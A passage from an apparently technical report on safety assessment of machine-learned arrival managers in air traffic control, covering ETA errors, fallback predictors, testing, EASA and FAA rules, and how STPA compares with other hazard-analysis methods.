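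When the queue is full, the check can leave controllers without a plan. Moving one aircraft to a time it can meet delays the aircraft behind it, and the software may find no order in which every aircraft can meet its time, and so publish nothing. It should instead publish the best order it has and mark the aircraft that cannot comply. The check also relies on the same wind forecast as many ETAs, so a bad forecast can cause it to accept a time that an aircraft cannot meet.

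Recorded landings are a poor test of a learned component required to predict undelayed arrivals, because controllers delayed some of those aircraft. In the flattened-peak example, a corrected model would appear to be nine minutes off for the last aircraft, and an evaluator who ranks models by average error would pick the biased model instead. A fairer test would use stretches of flight in which controllers gave no delaying instruction.

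### When the inputs leave the trained range

A simple monitor compares each input with its values in the training data. If it checked six independent inputs and warned when any of them fell outside the central 99% of its training values, it would warn about roughly 6% of ordinary aircraft. At 40 landings an hour, that is more than two false warnings an hour, and controllers would soon stop paying attention. The monitor would also miss unusual combinations, such as an easterly wind with a westward landing, which may each be common in the data but almost never occur together.

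Developers have little official help in choosing what to monitor. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) framework gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the operation into limits for the machine-learned component.

When the warning persists, the arrival manager switches to a conventional predictor based on aircraft performance and wind, which can suddenly increase workload. Suppose the two predictors' ETAs for the same aircraft differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 40 seconds, independently for each aircraft. Two neighbours whose ETAs were a minute apart then have a 14% chance of swapping places. In a queue of 20 such aircraft, two or three pairs would swap at once and nearly every target time would change, during the unusual weather that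 triggered the fallback.

The software can make the change less abrupt by keeping the current order and using the conventional predictor only for aircraft that have not yet joined the queue. The queue then contains two kinds of prediction for a while. If one kind runs 30 seconds later than the other, the gap between two adjacent aircraft with different kinds of prediction is wrong by 30 seconds. The sequence manager could allow for this error by widening the spacing there, which would add some delay.

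### Doubt and disagreement on the display

The Alicante assistant's designers told reviewers that they could add uncertainty estimates to the second and third levels of its explanations. A busy controller reads mainly the headline, so an uncertain landing sequence would still look settled.

For arrivals, uncertainty about the order matters more than uncertainty about each ETA. If ETA errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, two aircraft with ETAs 36 seconds apart have a 20% chance of arriving in the opposite order. A display that marked every pair with more than a 20% chance of reversal would mark all pairs less than 36 seconds apart. In heavy traffic there would be many, and if each controller settled a marked pair in their own way, the sectors would again be working to different orders. The displayed order should therefore stand until the sequence manager changes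 it.

The uncertainty estimate can itself be wrong. It comes from the same training data as the prediction, so a model may output a small uncertainty for wind conditions absent from that data. Live landings are also a poor check on the estimate, because once controllers follow the displayed order, the aircraft usually land in that order whether or not the model's 80% estimate was justified.

Making overrides visible is also difficult. Software that infers overrides from radar will sometimes record one when an aircraft has only met a headwind. Having controllers press a button would be more reliable but would give them another task at a busy moment. Controllers may also stop overriding if they suspect that managers count their overrides, so the organisation should restrict use of the records to safety work.

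### Runway changes and stopped data

For a change of landing direction at 10:00, the sequence manager would publish one landing order covering aircraft before and after the change, and every unit would acknowledge it. If the wind shifts later than expected and the manager postpones the change to 10:10, six or seven aircraft have to land in the old direction, and their ETAs move by four minutes, some earlier and some later. To avoid this disruption, the airport may keep to 10:00 even if the first aircraft then land with a tailwind. The procedure needs a wind limit beyond which the change must wait, regardless of the disruption.

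When data stop arriving, the display could show their age after two missed updates and grey out the times after a third. Removing the arrival order would be worse, because the affected controllers would lose the only plan they share with their neighbours. But if brief interruptions grey out the times several times a day, controllers will get used to working with greyed-out times.

### Replay and silent running

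The easiest test is to replay recorded traffic through the arrival manager. Engineers can count impossible target times, late changes to the landing order and false out-of-range warnings, and repeat the test after every software change. They should choose days with runway changes, storms or aborted landings. Stroeve and colleagues recommend testing the Alicante predictor on data from real operations and special conditions, such as abnormal wind and military aircraft.

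Replaying recorded traffic cannot show how controllers would have reacted to the new tool's sequence. Suppose the controller in the recording slowed aircraft B to follow aircraft A, but the tool puts B first. B still slows down in the replay because the recording is fixed. The tool then predicts that B will arrive late and moves A back to first place. Engineers might conclude that the tool corrected its own mistake, when B was late only because the controller had slowed it to follow A.

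In silent running, the tool processes live data alongside the system in use, but controllers don't see its output. This reveals problems that cleaned archive data can hide, such as late messages, missing flight plans and runway changes entered after they happen. It doesn't show how controllers would react to the tool.

Rare faults also take a long time to find. If a tool publishes no unsafe order in n independent landings, its true rate of unsafe orders is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 landings without an unsafe order, or 50 days at an airport with 600 landings a day. If only 5% of landings are towards the east, the same evidence for that direction takes 1,000 days. Landings on the same day share the same weather, so they are not independent, and the test would have to run even longer.

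### Several sectors, and advice that is wrong on purpose

Only a simulation with people can test whether units stay coordinated. It would need at least two en-route controllers, an approach controller and a sequence manager, in separate rooms with telephones. The organisers could delay one sector's update, postpone a runway change or trigger the fallback, then measure the gaps between aircraft at the merge point and how long the sectors work from different order numbers.

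Trials with people take a lot of effort. Stroeve and colleagues put the effort for the Alicante simulation at 90 days and eight people, compared with one day and seven people for the hazard analysis. Controllers took part in that simulation one at a time, but these trials need four people in each run, so eight runs with fresh participants need 32 people. For rare events, Stroeve and colleagues suggest a computer model of the aircraft, pilots, controllers and assistant, which engineers would run many times with varied reaction times. Engineers could use it to estimate the probability of a runway incursion and how that probability changes with traffic density, but they would still need realistic reaction times from trials with people.

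Stroeve and colleagues recommend putting erroneous sequencing advice into further simulations and measuring how well controllers detect it, which the Alicante trials did not do. The hazard analysis includes a similar suggestion to present false catch-up alerts in another trial or in later training.

A test of whether controllers catch wrong sequences would need more of them than a small trial usually contains. If controllers caught 29 out of 29, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10%. Each controller should see only one or two wrong sequences, among many sound changes, because controllers who saw many would start to expect errors. The researchers also have to count how often controllers reject sound advice, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error.

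Researchers should report each type of error separately, because only some types are visible on radar. They should also record when the controller notices each error, because noticing it after clearing a departure is too late.

Stroeve and colleagues also advised changes to the assistant's design and use, and its design and management teams accepted them all:

- Develop the arrival predictor with data from real operations.
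- Add an indicator of how certain the advice is, and teach controllers when it is less reliable.
- Make changes of order more prominent, recalculate faster and explain earlier, with optional sounds for critical warnings.
- Keep up refresher training and regular work without the assistant.
- Develop ways to monitor risk and learn from operations, and define the responsibilities and liability risks of developers, maintenance engineers, controllers and managers.
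- Make the advice less conservative, and consider adapting it to each controller's style.

The accepted changes still have to be built and tested, and Stroeve and colleagues judge that the assistant is not yet ready for tests in an operational environment. Controllers found its advice too cautious, but the extra margin may be compensating for prediction errors that nobody has measured in real traffic. The developers should measure those errors before they reduce the margin.

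### Assumptions to watch in service

Every test relies on assumptions that may stop being true after the tool enters service. An organisation can monitor each assumption with an indicator and set a trigger that requires someone to act.

| Assumption | Indicator | Trigger and response |
|---|---|---|
| All units use the same order | How long any two units display different order numbers | More than 60 seconds with affected aircraft within 30 minutes of the merge point: stop automatic reordering and telephone the units |
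| ETAs are as accurate as in the tests | Average signed error over the last 50 undelayed stretches of flight | More than 13 seconds early or late: warn the sequence manager and prepare the fallback |
| Controllers notice changes of order | Share of changes that no controller confirms or rejects | More than 5% in a week: review the display and the workload |

The 13-second trigger is about three times the standard deviation expected from random variation in the average. If individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the average of 50 has a standard deviation of 30/√50, or 4.2 seconds. Aircraft that fly through the same wind have similar errors, so the real average would vary more and the trigger would go off more often than if the errors were independent. The organisation should calculate the average separately for each direction of arrival, because a combined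 average can hide a fault that makes one stream late and another early, as in the runway-change scenario.

The third indicator requires an "accept" button, which the Alicante assistant lacks. Controllers may press such a button out of habit, so the organisation should also repeat the test with wrong advice during training.

### When the model changes

Retraining a model can change many landing orders even if the surrounding code stays the same. Each set of trained parameters therefore needs its own version number, a replay of the difficult days and a period of silent running. Engineers should compare average errors and also count how often the new version orders a pair of aircraft differently from the old one. All centres should switch at an agreed time and keep the old version ready.

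Under the early requirements for the Alicante assistant, controllers would give it feedback for "continuous learning and adjustment". The assessment by Stroeve and colleagues covers only systems that do not update themselves in operation, because a system that keeps changing has no stable version to assess. A compromise is to store the feedback and use it to train the next version, which then goes through the tests. Controllers would then wait longer for a model that fits a new arrival procedure, and may have to use the conventional predictor in the meantime.

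EASA's *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (2025) tells manufacturers of ordinary equipment to anticipate minor changes and capture them in their part numbers. With a learned component, it is hard to decide whether a change is minor, because the average error may not show this.

### Binding rules and drafts in late 2026

European law already regulates air traffic equipment, whether or not it contains a learned component. Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 covers its certification and declaration, and Regulation (EU) 2023/1769 covers the approval of organisations that design or produce it. EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) proposes changes to the guidance on both. Equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft needs a certificate from EASA, while lighter procedures apply to some other equipment. The maker of an arrival manager could argue for a lighter procedure because target times serve throughput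 rather than separation, but the argument is weaker if the same product also displays the traffic. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 also requires an air traffic service provider to assess the safety of a change to its systems before making it, and to set criteria for monitoring it afterwards.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, affects air traffic management indirectly. It amended the basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

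The aviation rules that would specify this are still drafts. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07). The proposal's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list air traffic service providers and controllers among those affected. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) described it as the first of two proposals, with the second planned for 2026. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that the second proposal, for individual fields of aviation, was still to come.

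EASA's guidance is further along but is not law. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with them. Stroeve and colleagues place the Alicante assistant in the lower half of Level 2. One objective in the guidance is to define when an explanation appears, given how urgent the situation is, and the assistant's designers turned this into a requirement for minimum delay. Only draft guidance covers a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning, because EASA (2026) first addressed that technique in Proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until August.

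In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions to ask applicants, such as whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations and how the organisation will detect drifting data and declining performance after deployment. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. An applicant would have trouble with these questions if its only safeguard against a wrong landing order were that the controller would notice it.

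Regulators usually let the provider choose the method of analysis. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025) explains that they judge whether the chosen method addresses the critical safety problems. It lists STPA as an option for air traffic control automation, so a provider may use it, but an authority is unlikely to require it.

In the United States, the FAA both operates and regulates air traffic control. Its internal safety policy requires staff to assess the risks of changes to the airspace system, including new software. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan, not a rule. It treats models that stay fixed in service separately from those that keep learning, and sets no minimum accuracy or detection rate for a learned arrival manager.

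## What does STPA add, and what can it not show?

A good engineer might have written several of those requirements without STPA. Software engineers routinely number the versions of a shared list, for example. The case for STPA depends on whether it helps analysts find problems they would otherwise miss, and most of the published evidence on this comes from other aviation systems. The worked figures below are again illustrative.

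### Speed advice for arriving aircraft

A close precedent is an analysis of interval management, in which controllers space arriving aircraft by adjusting their speeds. In the ground-based version, software suggests a speed to the en-route controller, who may pass it on to the crew. In the flight-deck version, the controller gives the crew a spacing to keep from another aircraft, and onboard equipment suggests speeds.

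Cody Fleming, Seth Placke and Nancy Leveson of MIT applied STPA to both versions in 2013. Harkleroad, Vela and Kuchar assessed their work for the FAA in *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results* (2013). The reviewers worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which had a contract with the analysts' laboratory, so the review was not fully independent.

In the ground-based control structure, the software advises the controller and the controller instructs the crew. The software does not always receive feedback about changes to the flight plan or turns that controllers have ordered, so it can keep calculating speeds for a route the aircraft has left.

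The MIT team identified 43 unsafe control actions for this version. In four of them, the controller:

- gives no clearance when the aircraft's present paths lead to a loss of separation;
- passes on a speed that brings the aircraft into conflict with other traffic;
- gives the speed to the wrong aircraft;
- gives a clearance that was safe earlier, after another clearance has changed the traffic.

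Possible causes include a controller's mistaken belief that the software has checked its speed advice for conflicts, or that an aircraft with no advice needs no change of speed. The official description of interval management contradicts both beliefs. Under the resulting requirements, controllers must deal with an immediate conflict before any spacing goal, and must resolve it even when the software can't calculate a valid speed.

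For the flight-deck version, the team described two controllers in separate facilities who each issue a safe spacing instruction, but the aircraft come into conflict later, when their streams merge. The proposed remedies were to show each facility the other's active instructions or have software check the instructions against each other.

Harkleroad and colleagues found the early steps of STPA systematic and repeatable, but not the last one, in which analysts turn causes into requirements. One requirement gave a figure for the accuracy of the positions that aircraft broadcast, but the reviewers could not tell where the figure came from or whether the spacing software needed it. The analysis team had taken another requirement from existing ones for collision-avoidance equipment. The analysis also seems to have missed the simple hazard that the new speed advice might cover other information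 on the controller's screen. The reviewers recommended that the FAA use STPA early in development, alongside its existing methods.

### What carries over to a learned arrival manager

Much of this applies directly to arrival managers. In both cases, the software advises a controller who remains responsible for separation, and it has an incomplete record of what the controller has done. The two facilities with incompatible spacing instructions closely resemble the two sectors working from different lists.

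The mistaken belief that no advice means no change is even more dangerous with a learned ETA. In interval management, better training could correct this belief. But when a model has learned the usual delays, a displayed time to lose of zero can reinforce it.

Other parts carry over less well. The MIT analysis concerned speed and spacing, whereas an arrival manager also chooses the landing order. The ground-based study covered en-route controllers and pilots, but not the approach controllers who have to repair a bad sequence. There was also no training data to examine and no retrained model to compare with the old one.

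Harkleroad and colleagues listed several uses of STPA that the study had not demonstrated, including analysis of interactions between separately designed systems, flaws in the development process, and the period when a system switches between ways of working. For a learned arrival manager, these correspond to the link with flow management, the choice of training data, and a runway change or a switch to the fallback predictor. The adaptations by Diemert and Weber and by Qi and colleagues address the last two, but neither team tried its method on air traffic control.

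Researchers also disagree about when to use STPA. The Lincoln reviewers thought it most useful early, because analysts need only a description of the parts and who controls what. Fleming and Leveson (2015) wrote in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* that STPA is more useful later, when more of the design exists. They had a reason to stress the difference, because they were introducing a new technique for the early stage, in which the analyst reads the plain-language description of a concept and works out who would act as controller, actuator and sensor.

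For an arrival manager, both views are partly right. A rough control structure is enough to show that two centres might work to different arrival sequences. But nobody could have found the faulty selector in the runway-change scenario until a developer had decided to train two models and written the rule for choosing between them. A provider would therefore have to do the analysis early and revisit it whenever the design changed.

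### Do analysts find more with STPA?

The developers of STPA have compared it with an official analysis of another air traffic procedure. The In-Trail Procedure lets an aircraft over the ocean climb or descend through the level of another aircraft on the same track, with less than the usual separation. *Assuring Safety of NextGen Procedures* (Fleming, Leveson and Placke, 2013) identified 19 safety requirements missing from both official documents. One concerned emergencies that force the other aircraft to deviate from its flight plan. The official analysis assumed that this aircraft would keep to its plan during the manoeuvre, so it provided no procedure for such an emergency.

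That is a serious omission, but the total of 19 is weaker evidence. Harkleroad and colleagues point out that analysts who may have seen an earlier analysis need to find only one more hazard to outperform it. They found no report showing that STPA had also reproduced every hazard found by other methods.

Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) describe a later and better test in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. About 20 FAA specialists joined experts from EASA, ICAO, NASA and the Brazilian aviation authority ANAC. More than 80% of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. They learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard assessments. They did not find out which problems had appeared in service until after the analysis.

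The participants found safety-critical flaws in aircraft systems that professional teams using current methods had overlooked. On every question in the closing survey, more than two-thirds agreed, including on whether STPA addresses important gaps in current practice. All who answered thought STPA was a better way to identify assumptions about people and automation. Most also believed it would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably, though some had missed part of the discussion of that aircraft.

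Withholding the later problems was a strength, because it kept the participants from working backwards from a known answer. But the standard methods were bound to do badly on problems that they had already missed and that later appeared in service. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and two equally good methods each find 80 of them, independently. The first method misses 20, and the second finds 16 of those. Counting only the flaws that the first method missed would credit the second with 16 and the first with none. A fairer comparison would also count the flaws that only the first method found.

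Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. Much of the evidence is the opinion of people who had just taken part in workshops on the method. The FAA participants came from the agency's aircraft certification service, so their experience may not transfer fully to control rooms. Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the project did not cover a complete certification and that the findings are not the agencies' official positions.

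Their strongest case concerns an aircraft engine control system. After the system had passed its safety reviews and two years of flight tests, analysts applied STPA and identified 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour. Other aircraft had control systems with the same intended functions, which the FAA had approved without STPA. On two later flights, one of these aircraft lost both engines when its control system shut them down, as the earlier analysis had described. A prediction is better evidence than an explanation made after the event, although an analysis that makes dozens of predictions is more likely to have one match.

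### Other methods at Alicante

The assessment of the Alicante assistant gives an idea of what a team can find without STPA. One of the seven methods Stroeve and colleagues report was the hazard analysis with controllers, formally a hazard and operability study. The team went through a diagram of the controller's tasks, using guidewords to ask how each step could go wrong in normal use, during a change of shift and during an aborted landing.

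| Method | What the team examined | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scanning | Regulation, safety management and operations | 1 day, 2 people |
| User requirements analysis | Division of work between controller and assistant | 5 days, 10 people |
| Task analysis | Steps in the controller's work | 2 days, 4 people |
| Hazard and operability study | Ways in which those steps could go wrong | 1 day, 7 people |
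| Heuristic evaluation | 95 human-factors requirements | 1 day, 6 people |
| Simulation with controllers | Use of the prototype | 90 days, 8 people |
| Responsibility and liability analysis | Who answers for what | 1 day, 2 people |

The six methods other than simulation would have taken only about 75 person-days in total, even if everyone had worked full time on the days listed. The safety scan took the least effort, yet early in the design it raised some of the main concerns about learned arrival tools: whether controllers would detect wrong advice, how their skills might change, and how to avoid complacency.

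Across its brainstorming, hazard study and simulations, the team covered many of the causes identified above for arrival managers:

| Cause of a hazard | In the Alicante assessment |
|---|---|
| The learned model meets traffic unlike its training data | Unusual wind and military aircraft |
| The controller misses a change of order | First published scenario |
| The controller rejects the advice, rightly or wrongly | Second published scenario |
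| The controller relies too much on the tool | Listed as a risk to safe use |
| The tool stops working | Listed among the conditions that could vary |

The team also listed a case missing from the illustrative tables for arrivals: the crew of a departing aircraft might misunderstand a change of order and enter the runway without clearance. This fits readily into STPA as an unsafe control action by the flight crew, but an analyst who concentrates on the software and the controllers can easily overlook it.

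The assessment can't show whether its methods would have found disagreement between en-route sectors or the effects of flow management, because both lay outside the job of a tower tool. A guideword such as "late" works much like STPA's question about commands that come too late. The methods probably differ in where they start, since a diagram of one controller's tasks directs attention to that controller, while a control structure includes everyone who can command the aircraft. A hazard study that began with a diagram of several control rooms might find the same problems as STPA.

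Stroeve and colleagues name STPA as a possible addition to their methods and say that they have not compared their framework with other approaches. The assistant would suit such a comparison. Two teams could work independently from the same design documents, one applying STPA and the other the hazard study. Harkleroad and colleagues call this kind of test ideal because it would show what each team missed as well as what it found.

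### Hazards without probabilities

STPA does not estimate how often anything will happen. In 2013, Harkleroad and colleagues noted that the FAA's safety process required a likelihood estimate for new operational concepts, so STPA alone could not satisfy it. A provider also has practical reasons to want such an estimate, because a fault that brings two aircraft together once a week needs a different response from one that might do so once in a thousand years.

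Fleming and colleagues reply that nobody can verify probabilities for errors that depend on circumstances, such as a controller's confusion about which of two sources to believe. They criticise the In-Trail Procedure's official fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of separate failures, for treating crew and controller errors as independent when each can influence the other.

Such an assumption can change the answer greatly. Suppose each of two en-route controllers has a 1% chance of failing to notice that the landing order on the screen is out of date. If their errors are independent, both will miss it once in 10,000 cases. But both screens may lack any sign of the data's age. If, as a result, one controller has a 50% chance of missing the problem when the other does, both will miss it once in 200 cases, 50 times as often.

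This is a good argument against careless probability estimates, but not against all of them. The 50% in the example is also a probability, and researchers could estimate it in a simulator. Some quantities in arrival management are easy to measure, such as how often two aircraft land in the opposite order to the one predicted. An analyst can use STPA to find a scenario, and someone else can then estimate how often it would occur, for instance with the computer model of runway operations that Stroeve and colleagues propose. If no sound estimate is possible, the provider should say so and add a safeguard rather than enter a guess in the safety case.

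### Several hundred requirements

The 43 unsafe control actions in the interval-management study led to nine high-level safety constraints. Harkleroad and colleagues report that each constraint expands into 30 to 60 detailed requirements, or 270 to 540 in all. Some requirements are duplicates, because different unsafe actions can have the same remedy.

Requirements can also conflict, and the reviewers found no formal step in STPA for resolving such conflicts. Two of the requirements proposed for the arrival manager could conflict. If every unit has to acknowledge a new order, the order takes effect later, and by then the rule against late swaps may block it. An analyst who derived the two requirements from separate scenarios would have no reason to compare them.

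The first remedy is to group requirements by what they prevent. Crews read clearances back to the controller, and this one habit protects against many kinds of mistake. In an arrival manager, showing the order number and the age of the data would help with lost updates, frozen screens and disagreements over the telephone.

The reviewers also cite a US military standard that ranks designing out a hazard first, protective devices and warnings next, and procedures and training last. By this standard, sending controllers' instructions to the software is better than training controllers to recognise advice based on an old route. The ranking helps a team choose between remedies for one hazard, but not decide which hazard to tackle first.

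In 2013, STPA gave all its safety constraints the same priority and left experts to rank them. A team could borrow a simple scale from the framework of Stroeve and colleagues, who rate each aspect of a design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and assign more than one level when the evidence is inconclusive. They rated the safety of the final Alicante prototype as tolerable to acceptable, and judged that liability might be unacceptable. The scale shows uncertainty, but a team that applied it to several hundred unsafe actions might put most of them on the same two levels.

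Severity would not distinguish them well either, because almost any loss of separation could end in a collision. Another option is to compare the time left when someone can first notice the problem with the time needed to correct it. The ranking below illustrates this, using some figures from the earlier examples.

| Unsafe control action | Time left | Time needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow managers release 40 flights an hour for 34 places, and notice after 40 minutes | 45 min until the first diversion | 60 min for held departures to reduce arrivals | −15 min |
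| Arrival manager moves A behind B, so that A must lose 80 seconds | 20 min until the merge point | 27 min by slowing down in cruise | −7 min |
| Arrival manager leaves 30 seconds too little behind a heavy aircraft | 10 min until landing | 3.5 min by slowing from 210 to 180 knots | 6.5 min |

The flow managers' mistake ranks first, although it seems the least urgent on a radar screen. The ranking depends on which remedy the analyst assumes. If there were enough free airspace for A to take a detour instead, the swap would rank much lower. The margin also does not reflect how often each problem occurs, so a team should use it to decide what to study first but not to rule anything out.

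### Different analysts, different answers

An STPA is limited by what its analysts know. The MIT analysts were experts in the method but not in air traffic control, and Harkleroad and colleagues recommend that future studies have full-time support from specialists. For a learned arrival manager, the team would need controllers from more than one unit and somebody who knows how the developers chose the training data. Without that person, the analysts might never learn that the software contains two ETA models.

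Skill in the method also matters. The reviewers had seen newcomers use the word "hazard" inconsistently or apply STPA only superficially. Thomas and Van Houdt advise every project to include a facilitator, typically someone with years of experience on large STPA projects. They also report that the FAA did not yet have enough staff with the practical experience to judge STPA submissions.

Both points are reasonable, but they make the method harder to test. The Lincoln reviewers suggest that people who report little benefit from STPA may lack the skill to use it properly. If supporters can always explain a poor result this way, no result could count against the method. An organisation that wants a fair trial should agree on the team's qualifications before the work begins.

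No one can prove that an STPA is complete. Leveson and Thomas claim that the four kinds of unsafe control action are complete, but that claim covers only the ways a listed command can be unsafe. The analyst may still miss a command or a situation. The reviewers reply that the same limit applies to every method except formal mathematical proof, which is usually possible only for the simplest systems.

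A provider could still estimate how much its analysts have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 loss scenarios, a second team working separately finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so its 30 may be about half of all there are. The estimated total is

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the teams found 50 different scenarios, which leaves about ten that neither found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The calculation assumes that all scenarios are equally easy to find, which is unlikely. Both teams will probably find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones, so the true total is likely higher than 60.

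### What STPA cannot tell about a model's accuracy

An analyst can complete every step of STPA without learning whether an ETA model is usually wrong by ten seconds or by two minutes. A sound control structure does not make the predictions more accurate. The analyst also needs tests on data to set the threshold for an out-of-range warning.

STPA helps a team decide which errors to measure. Suppose model X is wrong by 30 seconds for every aircraft, while model Y is wrong by 20 seconds for 95% of aircraft and by 220 seconds for the other 5%. Both have an average error of 30 seconds, so a developer who compared only averages would rate them equally. But suppose the analysis has shown that an error of more than 90 seconds, a whole place in the queue, can create a conflict that controllers have no time to resolve. Model X never makes an error that large, but at 40 landings an hour model Y makes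 two an hour on average.

Someone also has to check that the resulting safeguards work. Harkleroad and colleagues knew of no controlled experiment showing that requirements from STPA prevent the hazards they address, and they suggest simulating a system with and without those requirements. For the arrival manager, a team could run the proposed simulation of a delayed update with and without numbered orders. If numbering the orders did not make the gaps at the merge point safer, the requirement would have failed.
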